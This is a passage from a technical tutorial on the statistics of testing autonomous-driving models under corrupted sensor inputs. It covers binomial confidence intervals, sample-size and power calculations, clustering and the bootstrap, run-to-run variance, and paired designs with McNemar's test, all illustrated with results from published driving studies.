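The last column of the table uses the formula in most introductory textbooks, known as the Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The Wald interval uses the observed rate p̂ under the square root, where the Wilson interval uses the unknown true rate p. With no collisions in 220 routes, the Wald interval has zero width, as if the test had proved that the system never crashes. With one collision, its lower limit is negative. With ten, it looks reasonable, but its upper limit, which matters most to a safety engineer, is 7.3%, almost one percentage point lower than the other two methods give.

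More runs do not reliably make the textbook 95% interval more accurate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that when the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 runs but 79.2% of the time with 592.

The drop occurs because the upper limit of the textbook interval after exactly one collision falls from 0.5006% with 591 runs to 0.4997% with 592, just below the true rate of 0.5%. Every test with exactly one collision then gives an interval that misses the true rate. At this rate, about 15% of tests have exactly one collision. Another 5% have none, and their interval of 0% to 0% always misses. With more runs, the share of intervals that contain the true rate recovers to 94.8% at 953 runs, then falls to 85.2% at 954, when tests with two collisions begin to miss as well.

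Many textbooks allow the formula if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5. Brown and colleagues object that nobody can check this condition because p is unknown. Even when the condition holds and the number of runs is very large, the interval may contain the true rate only 87.5% of the time or less. Raising the threshold to 10 improves this figure only to 92.6%.

"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" recommends the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for 40 runs or fewer, and the Agresti-Coull interval for more than 40 because it is simple. To calculate the Agresti-Coull interval at 95% confidence, the tester adds two collisions and two collision-free runs to the data and applies the textbook formula. The clean run had 12 collisions in 224 routes, which gives an interval of 3.0% to 9.3%, close to the Wilson interval of 3.1% to 9.1%.

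### When there are no collisions

In the run by Li and colleagues, the car hit no static objects on any of the 220 routes. The true rate of such collisions could still be above zero. If it is p, the probability of 220 routes without one is (1 − p)^220. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 220 routes it gives 1.4%, or about one route in 73. This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the upper side. The two-sided intervals in the table put only 2.5% on that side, so their upper limit is higher, at 1.7%.

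Showing that the collision rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 collision-free runs, nearly 14 times the number of routes in Bench2Drive. Driving the same 220 routes 14 times would not be equivalent to driving 3,000 different ones, because the repeats add no new situations.

Planning for zero failures is also optimistic. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) considers a simple car that must brake for objects on a straight road. It calculates how many samples are needed to show that the car's perception system overestimates the distance to an object, and so fails to trigger the brakes, in fewer than one case in 1,000. If the true failure rate is half that limit, a tester needs 19,439 samples for an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence. At the same true rate, 3,000 samples would contain no failures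 only about 22% of the time. The larger sample allows for the few failures that will probably occur.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues use exact one-sided intervals and advise testers to choose a conservative method for safety claims. The exact interval suits such claims better than the Wilson interval because its error rate never exceeds the stated rate.

### Did the fog make a difference?

The Wilson intervals for the clean and foggy runs, 2.5% to 8.2% and 6.7% to 14.7%, overlap. Readers often take an overlap as proof that two results do not differ, but this is a mistake. Both rates would have to be wrong in opposite directions at once for the true difference to be zero, and that is less likely than either error alone. The standard error of the difference between two separate groups of n runs is

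√( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n )

The standard error of the difference here is 2.5 percentage points. The observed difference is 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 10.3 points. The fog probably raised the collision rate, but the increase could be anywhere from about half a point to ten points. This calculation treats the two sets of runs as if they used different routes, and a paired analysis can estimate the difference more precisely.

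A tester can use the same standard error to plan the number of runs. A test at the usual 5% level detects a difference when the observed value is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed value would exceed the threshold only half the time. For an 80% chance of detection (80% *power*), the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

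n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₂ − p₁)²

For 5% against 10%, this is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 runs in each group.

| Clean rate | Corrupted rate | Runs needed in each group | Expected collisions in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 140 | 28 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 65 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,470 | 184 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 71 |

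Detecting a doubling of the collision rate takes between 65 and 71 collisions, whether the rate starts at 5% or at 0.1%. Rarer collisions require more runs because each run contributes less information. Testers reading a benchmark table should therefore look at the number of collisions before the number of runs.

With 220 routes in each group, the chance of detecting a rise in collision rate from 5% to 10% is only about 52%. A test this small also exaggerates the differences it detects. An observed difference has to reach about 4.9 points to count as significant, so the significant differences average nearly 7 points when the true difference is 5.

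### Eighteen collisions among 15,357 results

Open-loop benchmarks have far more results than closed-loop ones, but far fewer of them are collisions. Li and colleagues provide the counts for nuScenes. The planning model they test, MOVER, gives extra weight to parts of the scene that hardly change from frame to frame, such as a waiting pedestrian. A control version spreads the same weight evenly over the scene.

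The evaluation used the 5,119 frames of the nuScenes validation set that have a complete recording of the following three seconds. For each frame, the software checked for overlaps with other road users after one, two and three seconds, which gives 3 × 5,119 = 15,357 checks.

| | Overlaps at 1 s | At 2 s | At 3 s | Total | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 | 5 | 23 | 29 | 0.1888% |
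| MOVER | 1 | 3 | 14 | 18 | 0.1172% |

The 38% fall in the rate comes from a difference of only 11 overlaps. One overlap changes the average rate by 0.0065 percentage points, which is enough to change the third decimal place of these percentages.

Li and colleagues tested the difference with an exact binomial test. If both models collided equally often, each of the 47 events would be equally likely to come from either model. A split at least as uneven as 29 to 18 would then occur with probability p = 0.14. For p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, the split would have had to be about 31 to 16. Against a stronger control with 31 events, the test gives p = 0.09.

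Even these values are too favourable to the model, as its developers point out. The test assumes independent events, but "one observation can collide at several horizons and consecutive observations share a scene". Counting only the three-second results removes the overlap between horizons. The split is then 23 to 14, and the same test gives p = 0.19. The effect of shared scenes is harder to estimate.

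By the sample-size formula, distinguishing a collision rate of 0.19% from one of 0.12% with 80% power would require about 47,000 independent pairs for each model, three times as many as nuScenes provides. Li and colleagues call the collision results "directional" and print the counts beside the rates. Without the counts, a reader would see only that the new model's collision rate is more than a third lower. The same caution applies to open-loop runs with corrupted inputs, where a rise from 0.12% to 0.19% could look like an effect of faint noise.

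In a few hundred runs, only strong corruption causes enough collisions for a clear result. BridgeAD's collision rate rose twentyfold when it lost every camera view, an increase that is obvious in a dataset of this size even if the results are not fully independent.

### Ten routes at severity 5

Closed-loop simulation is slow, and some studies use only a handful of routes. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* examines models that adjust a small part of their own parameters while driving, to compensate for corrupted inputs. Most of its tests are open-loop. The closed-loop check runs five models on DEV10, a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, with Gaussian noise at severity 5. The percentages of routes with a collision were:

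| Model | Clean | Noise | Noise, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| TCP-traj | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| TransFuser++ | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| SimLingo | 20% | 40% | 30% |

With ten routes, each collision adds ten percentage points to the collision rate. One collision gives a rate of 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.8% to 40.4% and a 95% exact interval of 0.3% to 44.5%. A system that crashes on one route in fifty could produce this result, and so could one that crashes on two in five.

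TransFuser++ improved the most with adaptation, from seven collisions to four. The Wilson intervals for its collision rate are 40% to 89% before adaptation and 17% to 69% after. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two small groups, gives p = 0.37, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons. The study also reports a recovery rate, the share of the performance lost to corruption that adaptation restores. This is 75% for TransFuser++ and 100% for TCP-traj, but TCP-traj's recovery consists of a single route.

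With adaptation, TCP-traj also completed three routes successfully under noise, compared with two on clean images. Adaptation is unlikely to make a model drive better under severity-5 noise than on clean images, so this difference is probably chance variation in a sample of ten routes.

Ten routes can still reveal a very large effect. SparseDriveV2 collided on two routes with clean images and on eight with noise (Fisher's test, p = 0.02). Over all five models, noise raised the number of collisions from 18 to 33 in 50 runs, and adaptation lowered it to 28. It is fairly clear that noise does harm, but the benefit of adaptation remains uncertain, particularly because the 50 runs cover the same ten routes five times.

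### Picking the best configuration

Where a model had several configurations, the study reports the one with the highest driving score after adaptation. This favours configurations that were lucky on these ten routes. It also tends to favour those with few collisions, because each collision multiplies the score by a penalty.

Suppose a model collides on 70% of routes under noise and adaptation has no effect. A tester tries five configurations on ten routes each and reports the one with the fewest collisions. Each configuration collides on seven routes on average, but the lowest of the five counts averages about 5.3. The tester would therefore report a collision rate of about 53%, an apparent improvement of 17 points that comes entirely from selecting the best result. There is a 22% chance that at least one configuration collides on four routes or fewer, as TransFuser++ did after adaptation.

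This calculation assumes that the five results are independent. Configurations of one model tend to collide in the same places on the same routes, which makes the bias smaller. The size of the bias in the published figures is therefore unknown, but it makes adaptation look better, because there was a choice of configurations only for the runs with adaptation.

Using the test data to choose a setting can have the same effect in a larger benchmark. Li and colleagues tried four values for one of MOVER's parameters and counted 26, 21, 18 and 23 collisions on nuScenes. The default is the value that gave 18, and the headline collision rate comes from the same 5,119 frames. If they chose the default because of these counts, the headline rate is probably somewhat too low.

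The remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of routes and measure it on another. For example, a tester could choose it on the ten DEV10 routes and measure it on the other 210 Bench2Drive routes. If there are too few routes to divide, the tester can choose the configuration before any corrupted run, or publish the counts for every configuration tried.

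## How many independent results does a test contain?

The binomial formulas assume that results are independent, meaning that a collision in one does not change the probability of a collision in another. Results from frames in the same recording are not independent. The labelled nuScenes frames are half a second apart and each planned path covers three seconds, so neighbouring paths mostly cover the same stretch of road at the same moments. A planner that overlooks a parked van in one frame will probably overlook it in the next.

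Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, developed monitors that warn when a planner's path is likely to end in a collision. To train and test the monitors, they flagged every frame in which the planned path came within a metre of another road user. VAD, one of the four planners they tested, had 463 flagged frames in the nuScenes validation set. They counted each unbroken run of flagged frames as one episode, and no planner had more than 115 episodes, so VAD's 463 frames came from at most 115 dangerous situations.

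### The design effect

A scene is a *cluster*, a group of results that resemble one another. Suppose that every frame has variance σ², that any two frames of the same scene have correlation r, and that frames of different scenes are unrelated. The sum over one scene of m frames then has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The first term comes from the frames themselves and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different frames. For the average of N frames, the variance is

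(σ² / N) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of frames by it gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames in 150 scenes, so m is about 40.1. At r = 0.3 the design effect is 1 + 39.1 × 0.3 = 12.7, and the set is as informative as 6,019 / 12.7, or about 470, independent frames.

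| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent independent frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6,019 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 4,330 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 2,040 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 1,230 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 470 |
| 1 | 40.1 | 150 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between frames of the same scene reduces the effective number of independent results by two thirds. At r = 1, all frames of a scene have the same outcome, so the test contains 150 independent results, one per scene.

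The correlation has to be estimated from the data, because it depends on the model, the measure and the corruption. Mud that stays on a lens for a whole scene probably produces a higher r than noise that changes with every frame. For collisions, the calculation needs only the number of collision frames in each scene. Take the rate of 0.2%, or 12 collision frames in 6,019, and two invented ways in which those 12 frames could be distributed. If xᵢ is the count in scene i, x̄ the average count and K the number of scenes, then for scenes of about equal length

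design effect ≈ ( K / (K − 1) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ) / ( N × p̂(1 − p̂) )

The numerator estimates the variance of the total count from the differences between scenes. The denominator is the binomial variance, here 12.0. If the 12 frames come from 12 different scenes, the numerator is 11.1, the design effect is about 1, and r is practically zero. If they come from two scenes with six frames each, the numerator is 71.5 and the design effect is 6.0, so r = (6.0 − 1) / 39.1 = 0.13. The published rate is 0.2% in both cases, but in the second it is based on two events.

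Closed-loop routes can also be clustered, for example by Bench2Drive's 44 scenario types. If results on the five routes of each type had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 2.2 and the 220 routes would be equivalent to 100 independent ones. This adjustment applies to claims about hazards in general, for which the 44 types are only a sample. If the claim concerns exactly these 44 types, the types are fixed and only the routes within each type vary.

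### Resampling whole scenes

The *cluster bootstrap* produces a confidence interval without an estimate of r. It also works for measures that have no simple variance formula. For nuScenes, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 150 scenes at random from the 150 in the validation set, putting each one back after it is drawn. Some scenes will appear two or three times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
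2. Keep all the frames of each drawn scene, as many times as the scene appears.
3. Recompute the collision rate, or any other metric, on these frames.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the results. The 2.5% and 97.5% points are the limits of the 95% interval.

To compare two systems, the tester evaluates both on the same drawn scenes and records the difference for each draw. Drawing single frames instead of scenes treats the frames as independent, which usually makes the interval too narrow.

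When the 12 collision frames are spread across 12 scenes, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of about 0.10% to 0.32%, close to the Wilson interval of 0.11% to 0.35%. When they all fall in two scenes, the interval is 0% to 0.5%. The lower end is 0% because 13% of the resamples contain neither scene.

Xiong and colleagues use this procedure for all their nuScenes results, resampling the 150 scenes 2,000 times. They call a difference significant only if its interval excludes zero. Their main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen colliding path than to a randomly chosen safe one. For the planner UniAD, their better monitor reached 90.3% and a simple rule that checks the planner's own predictions for overlaps reached 78.6%, a difference of 11.7 points with an interval of 8.3 to 15.1.

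Li and colleagues also resample the 150 scenes, but for trajectory error. Their model's paths were 39 mm closer to the human driver's than a control's were, with an interval of 30 to 47 mm. They note that this interval covers variation between scenes. They trained each nuScenes model only once, so it does not show how much of the gain would survive a second training run.

The tester must also choose what to resample, such as single scenes or whole driving logs. Several scenes can come from the same log, and so share a car, a day and a district. In simulations of survey-style data, *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* found that confidence intervals were generally more accurate when they allowed for the higher level of clustering, which here would be the log. The main exception was data with few higher-level clusters.

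### Why 14 scenes are too few

Xiong and colleagues repeated their comparison in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that renders new camera images from nuScenes recordings and adds a vehicle on a collision course. The test had 2,439 runs and 28,025 samples, about six times as many as the 4,650 nuScenes frames used for UniAD. But all of these came from 14 scenes, so Xiong and colleagues resampled whole scenes, each with all its runs. The better monitor's advantage over the simple rule was 7.4 points, with an interval of −0.9 to 14.4, more than twice as wide as the one from nuScenes.

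An interval from 14 clusters is both wide and unreliable. The bootstrap uses the observed scenes to represent all the scenes that could have been in the test, and 14 are too few to do that well. If scene averages follow a roughly normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from 14 of them is typically wrong by about 20%, compared with 6% for 150 scenes, and the interval's width is wrong by the same proportion. The estimated standard deviation also tends to be too small, since 14 scenes seldom include the rare extreme ones. The scenes in this test also counted unequally, since two of them supplied about 14% of the runs each and seven supplied less than 4% each.

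This problem also arises in medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, warn that one common way of adapting the bootstrap to clusters is valid only when there are many of them. *Comparison of small-sample standard-error corrections for generalised estimating equations* examined confidence intervals calculated from a formula instead. Without a correction, these intervals contained the true value too rarely in every simulated trial with 24 clusters or fewer. Neither study used driving data, but the cause is the same.

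For n clusters, *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* multiplies the variance by n/(n − 1) and replaces the factor 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. These corrections make the interval 14% wider for 14 clusters, but only about 1% wider for 150. They do not help if one unusual scene dominates the result, so a tester with as few as 14 scenes should publish the result for each scene.

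In braking tests in the same simulator, UniAD's collision rate in scenarios with a vehicle approaching from the side fell from 70.0% to 14.8% when the monitor could trigger the brakes. Each rate comes from 250 runs, 50 in each of five scenes. The 14.8% rate represents 37 collisions, which could all have come from a single difficult scene. Xiong and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals for these rates. The fall is large enough to be convincing, but the 14.8% rate is weak evidence of how often the car would crash in other scenes.

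### Four sources of variation

Scenarios are only one reason why a repeated test gives a different result.

| Source | What changes | How to sample it | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | road layout, traffic, hazard | more scenes or routes | any claim beyond the tested scenarios |
| Simulator runs | behaviour of other vehicles, physics, rounding errors | repeated runs, traffic seeds | any claim from a simulator that is not repeatable |
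| Model sampling | random choices in the model's output | sampling seeds | claims about models that choose outputs at random |
| Training | initial parameters, order of the data | new training runs | claims about a training method or model design |

A corruption program that draws random noise also has its own seed, so "three seeds" can mean different things. In the closed-loop tests by Li and colleagues, it means three separately trained models, while in other studies it means three drives by the same model in different traffic.

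Researchers can show that one released model collides more often in fog without any new training, because the model's parameters are fixed. To show that a training method makes models more robust to fog, they need to repeat the training, because a second run of the same method produces a different model.

The effect of retraining a model on its score varies between studies. *CLOVER (2026)* tested a planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses the PDM Score and always gives the same result for the same model and scenarios. Scores from three training runs differed by less than 0.02 points. *VLG-Drive (2026)* also used NAVSIM, to compare two ways of combining features from a language model and a geometry model. On a harder set of scenarios, the two designs scored 31.8 and 28.4 in the first training run, which is the one in the paper's main tables. The same design scored higher in all three runs,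 but the average gap was 2.0 points, compared with 3.4 in the first run.

Open-loop collision rates also vary with the training seed. Xiong and colleagues retrained the later modules of UniAD five times with different seeds. The collision rate at three seconds ranged from 0.51% to 0.70%, so a difference of 0.19 percentage points between two methods could come from the seed alone.

The variation was largest in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL (2026)*, which trained driving agents by trial and error in the MetaDrive simulator. It repeated one configuration with new training runs and tested each trained agent in 50 episodes. On the easy setting, the share of episodes that ended in what the paper calls a catastrophe ranged from 8% to 50% across agents, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 7.1 points over 50 episodes, so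 the agents themselves differed. The pooled rates of the two repetitions were 7 to 8 points apart at each level of difficulty, although the method was the same.

A consistent gain can remain unproven when there are few training runs. Li and colleagues trained their model three times, and it succeeded on 198, 195 and 200 of the 220 Bench2Drive routes. It beat both controls in every pairing, by one to five routes. A two-sided sign test, which considers only which model won each pair, gives p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25 when all three pairs favour the same model. At least six pairs would have to agree for p to fall below 0.05. Li and colleagues accordingly describe the gain as "consistent in sign but not statistically resolved".

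### The same command, two results

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification (2021)* notes that game engines, which simulators such as CARLA run on, are seldom deterministic. Fixing every seed may therefore not make a simulator repeat a run exactly.

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran the same CARLA scenario with the same traffic seed five times, using a byte-identical command for two of the runs. The five runs had two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. They matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine diverged. If this pattern is general, corrupted runs are probably less repeatable than clean ones, because more of them reach a collision.

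Repeated runs can also differ because of the model's own hardware. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings, *VLG-Drive* found that small differences in the graphics processor's calculations moved the first planned path by a few centimetres. Each later image depended on the changed position, so the difference grew. The score of a single drive, on a scale of 0 to 100, varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12 points on the same type of processor and 16 points across types. The average over the 54 drives repeated on the same type changed by only 0.4 points, because this noise is independent from drive to drive and largely cancels out. Over all 420 scenarios, the standard error of the average is about 12 / √420 ≈ 0.6 points.

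Bulat and colleagues tested seven driving agents on sets of scenarios in which one factor, such as the width of a gap between parked cars, changes in steps. They ran each step with three traffic seeds and pooled the results, treating every run as an independent draw whatever its seed. They then calculated intervals by resampling the runs within each step. This let them estimate where an agent's behaviour changes, with an interval that includes the simulator's noise.

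But three runs per step are few. An agent that passes a gap cleanly 70% of the time has a 34% chance of doing so in all three runs. Resampling three identical outcomes always returns the same outcome, so the bootstrap estimate of the noise at that step is zero. This is why one agent's overall accuracy has an interval of 0.50 to 0.50, which is too narrow, like the textbook interval after zero collisions. Bulat and colleagues acknowledge that more runs would help, but evaluating the seven agents already took about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

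They also tested a warehouse robot in another simulator, Isaac Sim, which was deterministic on their equipment. Five runs of the same scenario differed only because of random choices by the robot's control model. So before interpreting differences between repeated runs, a tester should run the same command twice and compare the results.

### More scenarios or more repeats?

Suppose a tester drives S scenarios R times each. Let σ_b² be the variance between scenarios, which reflects that some are harder than others, and σ_w² the variance between repeats of the same scenario. The average result then has variance

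σ_b² / S + σ_w² / (S × R)

With a fixed number of runs, S × R is constant, and so is the second term. The first term shrinks only if S grows. If a new scenario takes no more effort than a repeat, the tester should therefore run as many different scenarios as possible, once each.

A short pilot that runs some scenarios twice can estimate σ_w². For a yes/no outcome such as a collision, σ_w² is half the share of scenarios whose outcome changes between runs. In an invented example, the collision rate is 10% and the outcome changes in 9 of 100 scenarios. The total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, of which σ_w² is 0.045, leaving 0.045 for σ_b².

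| Plan | Total runs | Standard error of the collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 44 routes, 5 times each | 220 | 3.5 points |
| 220 routes, once each | 220 | 2.0 points |
| 220 routes, 3 times each | 660 | 1.7 points |
| 660 routes, once each | 660 | 1.2 points |

Unlimited repeats of the same 220 routes would reduce the standard error only to 1.4 points. Repeats are also slow. The scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables (2025)*, a study of CARLA, averaged about 13 minutes each. At that speed, 220 runs take 48 hours on one machine and 660 take six days.

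New scenarios may cost more than repeats, because someone has to design and check them. If preparing one scenario costs c_s and one run costs c_r, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

R = √( (c_s / c_r) × (σ_w² / σ_b²) )

If preparation costs as much as four runs and the two variances are equal, the best plan is two runs per scenario.

Repeats help more when the claim concerns only the tested scenarios, because σ_b² then drops out of the formula and only the randomness of the simulator and the model remains. They also help more when comparing clean and corrupted runs on the same routes, because part of the variation between routes cancels out. However, McNemar's test for such pairs needs adjusting if each route has several runs.

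For a claim about a training method, the formula has another term, σ_t² / T, where T is the number of training runs and σ_t² is the variance between them. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving (2025)* trained each configuration three times and evaluated each model nine times in CARLA. On a benchmark of 36 routes, this makes 972 drives per configuration, but they come from only three trained models. In the MetaDrive experiment, the standard deviation between trained agents was roughly 10 points after allowing for chance in the 50 episodes. With one trained agent, the standard error for the method would therefore be at least about 10 points, however many routes were tested. Five agents would lower that minimum to about 4.5.

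## What is gained by running the same scenarios clean and corrupted?

Some routes are harder than others, which adds noise to any average over routes. In a *paired comparison*, the tester runs the same routes with clean and corrupted sensor data and compares the results route by route. A difficult junction lowers both the clean score and the foggy one, so much of its effect cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other.

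### Why pairing reduces the noise

Let X be the result on a route in the clean condition and Y the result on the same route with corruption. The variance of the difference is

Var(Y − X) = σ_X² + σ_Y² − 2 × r × σ_X × σ_Y

where σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations across routes and r is the correlation between the two results. If the tester uses different routes for each condition, r is zero and the variances simply add up. With the same routes, r is usually positive, and the variance of the difference shrinks as r grows.

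Suppose that driving scores vary between routes with a standard deviation of 30 points in both the clean and corrupted conditions. With 220 different routes in each condition, the average difference has a standard error of 2.9 points. If the same 220 routes are used in both, and the correlation between their clean and corrupted scores is 0.8, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Without pairing, the tester would need 1,100 routes per condition for the same precision.

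The correlation between clean and corrupted results is higher when the route, rather than chance, largely determines the result. It probably also falls as severity rises, because faint noise barely changes a drive and stronger noise changes it more. If so, pairing helps most at low severities, where effects are small and hard to detect.

### Collisions and McNemar's test

The invented test of 220 routes had 10 collisions in clear air and 22 in fog. Treated as two separate groups, these counts gave an increase of 5.5 percentage points with an interval from about 0.6 to 10.3. If both runs used the same routes, the tester can sort the routes into a two-by-two table:

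| | Collision in fog | No collision in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision in clear air | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No collision in clear air | 13 | 197 | 210 |
| Total | 22 | 198 | 220 |

On 206 routes the outcome was the same in both conditions, so these routes don't show which condition is worse. The other 14 are *discordant pairs*, routes whose outcome differs between the two conditions. If fog made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates how often 14 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 1. With b and c as the two discordant counts,

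p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) × (1/2)^(b + c), summed over i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

and p is capped at 1. Here p = 2 × (1 + 14) / 16,384 = 0.002.

The same totals of 10 and 22 collisions could come from other tables:

| Collision in both | Only in fog | Only in clear air | Correlation r | Standard error of the difference | McNemar's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.5 points | 0.0005 |
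| 9 | 13 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.7 points | 0.002 |
| 5 | 17 | 5 | 0.29 | 2.1 points | 0.02 |
| 1 | 21 | 9 | 0 | 2.5 points | 0.04 |

The collision rates are 4.5% clean and 10% corrupted in every row, but the p-value varies almost a hundredfold. In the last row, the car collides on almost entirely different routes in the two conditions, so pairing gives the same standard error as separate groups would. In the second row, the interval for the increase narrows to between 2.2 and 8.7 percentage points. Readers can't tell which row applies from the two rates alone.

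A published comparison should therefore include both discordant counts. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design scientific instruments, reports them so that readers can see how few episodes a difference may come from. The comparison should also include the total number of pairs, because McNemar's test ignores it. A split of 13 to 1 has the same p-value in 220 routes as in 10,000, but the collision rate would rise by 5.5 percentage points in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

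Some software uses a chi-square approximation instead of the exact formula. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, uses the approximation for 25 or more discordant pairs and the exact test for fewer. For the split of 21 to 9, the approximation gives p = 0.045 and the exact test gives 0.043. For 13 to 1, the approximation gives 0.003 and the exact test 0.002. A computer can run the exact test on any such table, so testers have little reason to approximate.

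McNemar's test can also compare two systems under the same corruption. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with a hypothetical case of 20 tasks, where a new method solves 15 and the old one solves 8. The new method succeeds on 8 tasks where the old one fails, and fails on 1 where the old one succeeds, so p = 0.04. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives p = 0.05 for the same totals.

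### How many pairs a test needs

The required number of pairs depends on the difference δ between the two collision rates and on the share d of discordant pairs. For 80% power at the 5% level, a standard approximation is

n = ( 1.96 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − δ²) )² / δ²

In the example, the difference in collision rate, δ, is 12/220 = 0.0545. With 13 and 1 discordant pairs, the discordant share d is 14/220 = 0.0636 and the tester needs about 166 pairs (n). With 21 and 9, d is 0.136 and n is about 358. With separate routes for each condition, the tester would need about 350 routes per condition, so pairing saves about half the runs in the first case and none in the second.

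Testers rarely know d in advance and cannot calculate it from the collision rates alone, but a pilot on a few dozen pairs gives a rough value. The exact test needs a few more pairs than the approximation gives.

In a study with many corruptions, every corrupted condition can be paired with the same set of clean runs. This saves simulation time, but any chance error in the clean runs then affects every comparison. If the car happens to have unusually few collisions in them, every corruption will look more harmful than it is. Repeating the clean runs two or three times reduces this risk and adds little simulation time, since a study with 60 corrupted conditions already requires driving the routes 60 times.

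### A benchmark made of route pairs

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents a driving benchmark of 100 pairs of short CARLA routes, averaging 219 m. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic settings, but one contains a situation familiar from CARLA and the other an unfamiliar variant, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. These changes alter the simulated scene without degrading the sensor data, so they are not corruptions in the usual sense, but the same design would work for fog or noise.

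Seven learned driving models drove all the routes with three evaluation seeds. Their average success rate fell from 63% to 48% on the unfamiliar routes, and the mean of each model's relative loss was 22.8%.

Gerstenecker and colleagues publish no discordant counts, confidence intervals or significance tests. This matters little for models such as SimLingo, whose success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, too large a drop over 100 pairs to be chance. The success rate of Orion, which is built on a language model, fell from 52% to 46%. Those rates are compatible with anything from six routes lost and none gained, for which McNemar's test gives p = 0.03, to 52 lost and 46 gained, for which p is about 0.6.

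Results from small groups of routes are more doubtful. The benchmark has four categories of change and scores each with the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate. For unfamiliar obstacles that the car has to steer around, UniAD's score rose by 84%, from about 7 to 13. Unfamiliar obstacles are unlikely to help a car drive, so the increase is probably noise on a very low score.

The partner route must also differ only in the intended respect. In four of the benchmark's 17 scenario classes, such as a road completely blocked by trucks or pedestrians walking in the lane, the unfamiliar route contains a hazard that the familiar one lacks. The four models that scored best on familiar routes scored 53.6% lower on average in this category. Part of that drop may come from the extra hazard rather than from its unfamiliarity. Simulated corruption avoids this problem because both runs contain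 the same hazards.

### Running the clean condition twice

If a route has a collision in fog but not in clear air, the fog may not be the cause, because the simulator and the model can both behave differently from run to run. A *clean-against-clean control* measures how often the outcome changes without any corruption. The tester drives every route twice in the clean condition and counts the discordant pairs, in which only one of the two runs has a collision.

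Suppose the control for the 220 routes has 10 collisions in each of two clean runs. Eight routes have a collision in both runs, two only in the first and two only in the second. In the fog test, 13 routes had a collision only in fog, and the control suggests that about two of these would have had one on a second clean drive anyway. If instead only one route had a collision in both clean runs and nine switched in each direction, which routes had collisions would be close to random. That randomness would then be enough to explain the nine routes that fog seemed to make safer, in the last row of the table above.

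The control changes how many individual collisions the tester can attribute to fog, but not the estimate of the overall increase. Two clean runs have the same number of collisions on average, so nothing needs to be subtracted from the net increase of 12.

*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a control run can matter, though it concerns simulated robot arms rather than cars. When an arm seemed to be stuck, a small additional network, the corrector, took over for 40 steps and then handed control back. The researchers ran each test seed, which fixes the scene, with and without the corrector, and added a second run without it as the control run. Of the attempts that failed on a hammer task, 63.5% succeeded with the corrector and 43.2% succeeded when simply re-run, so about two thirds of the corrector's apparent successes would have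 happened without it.

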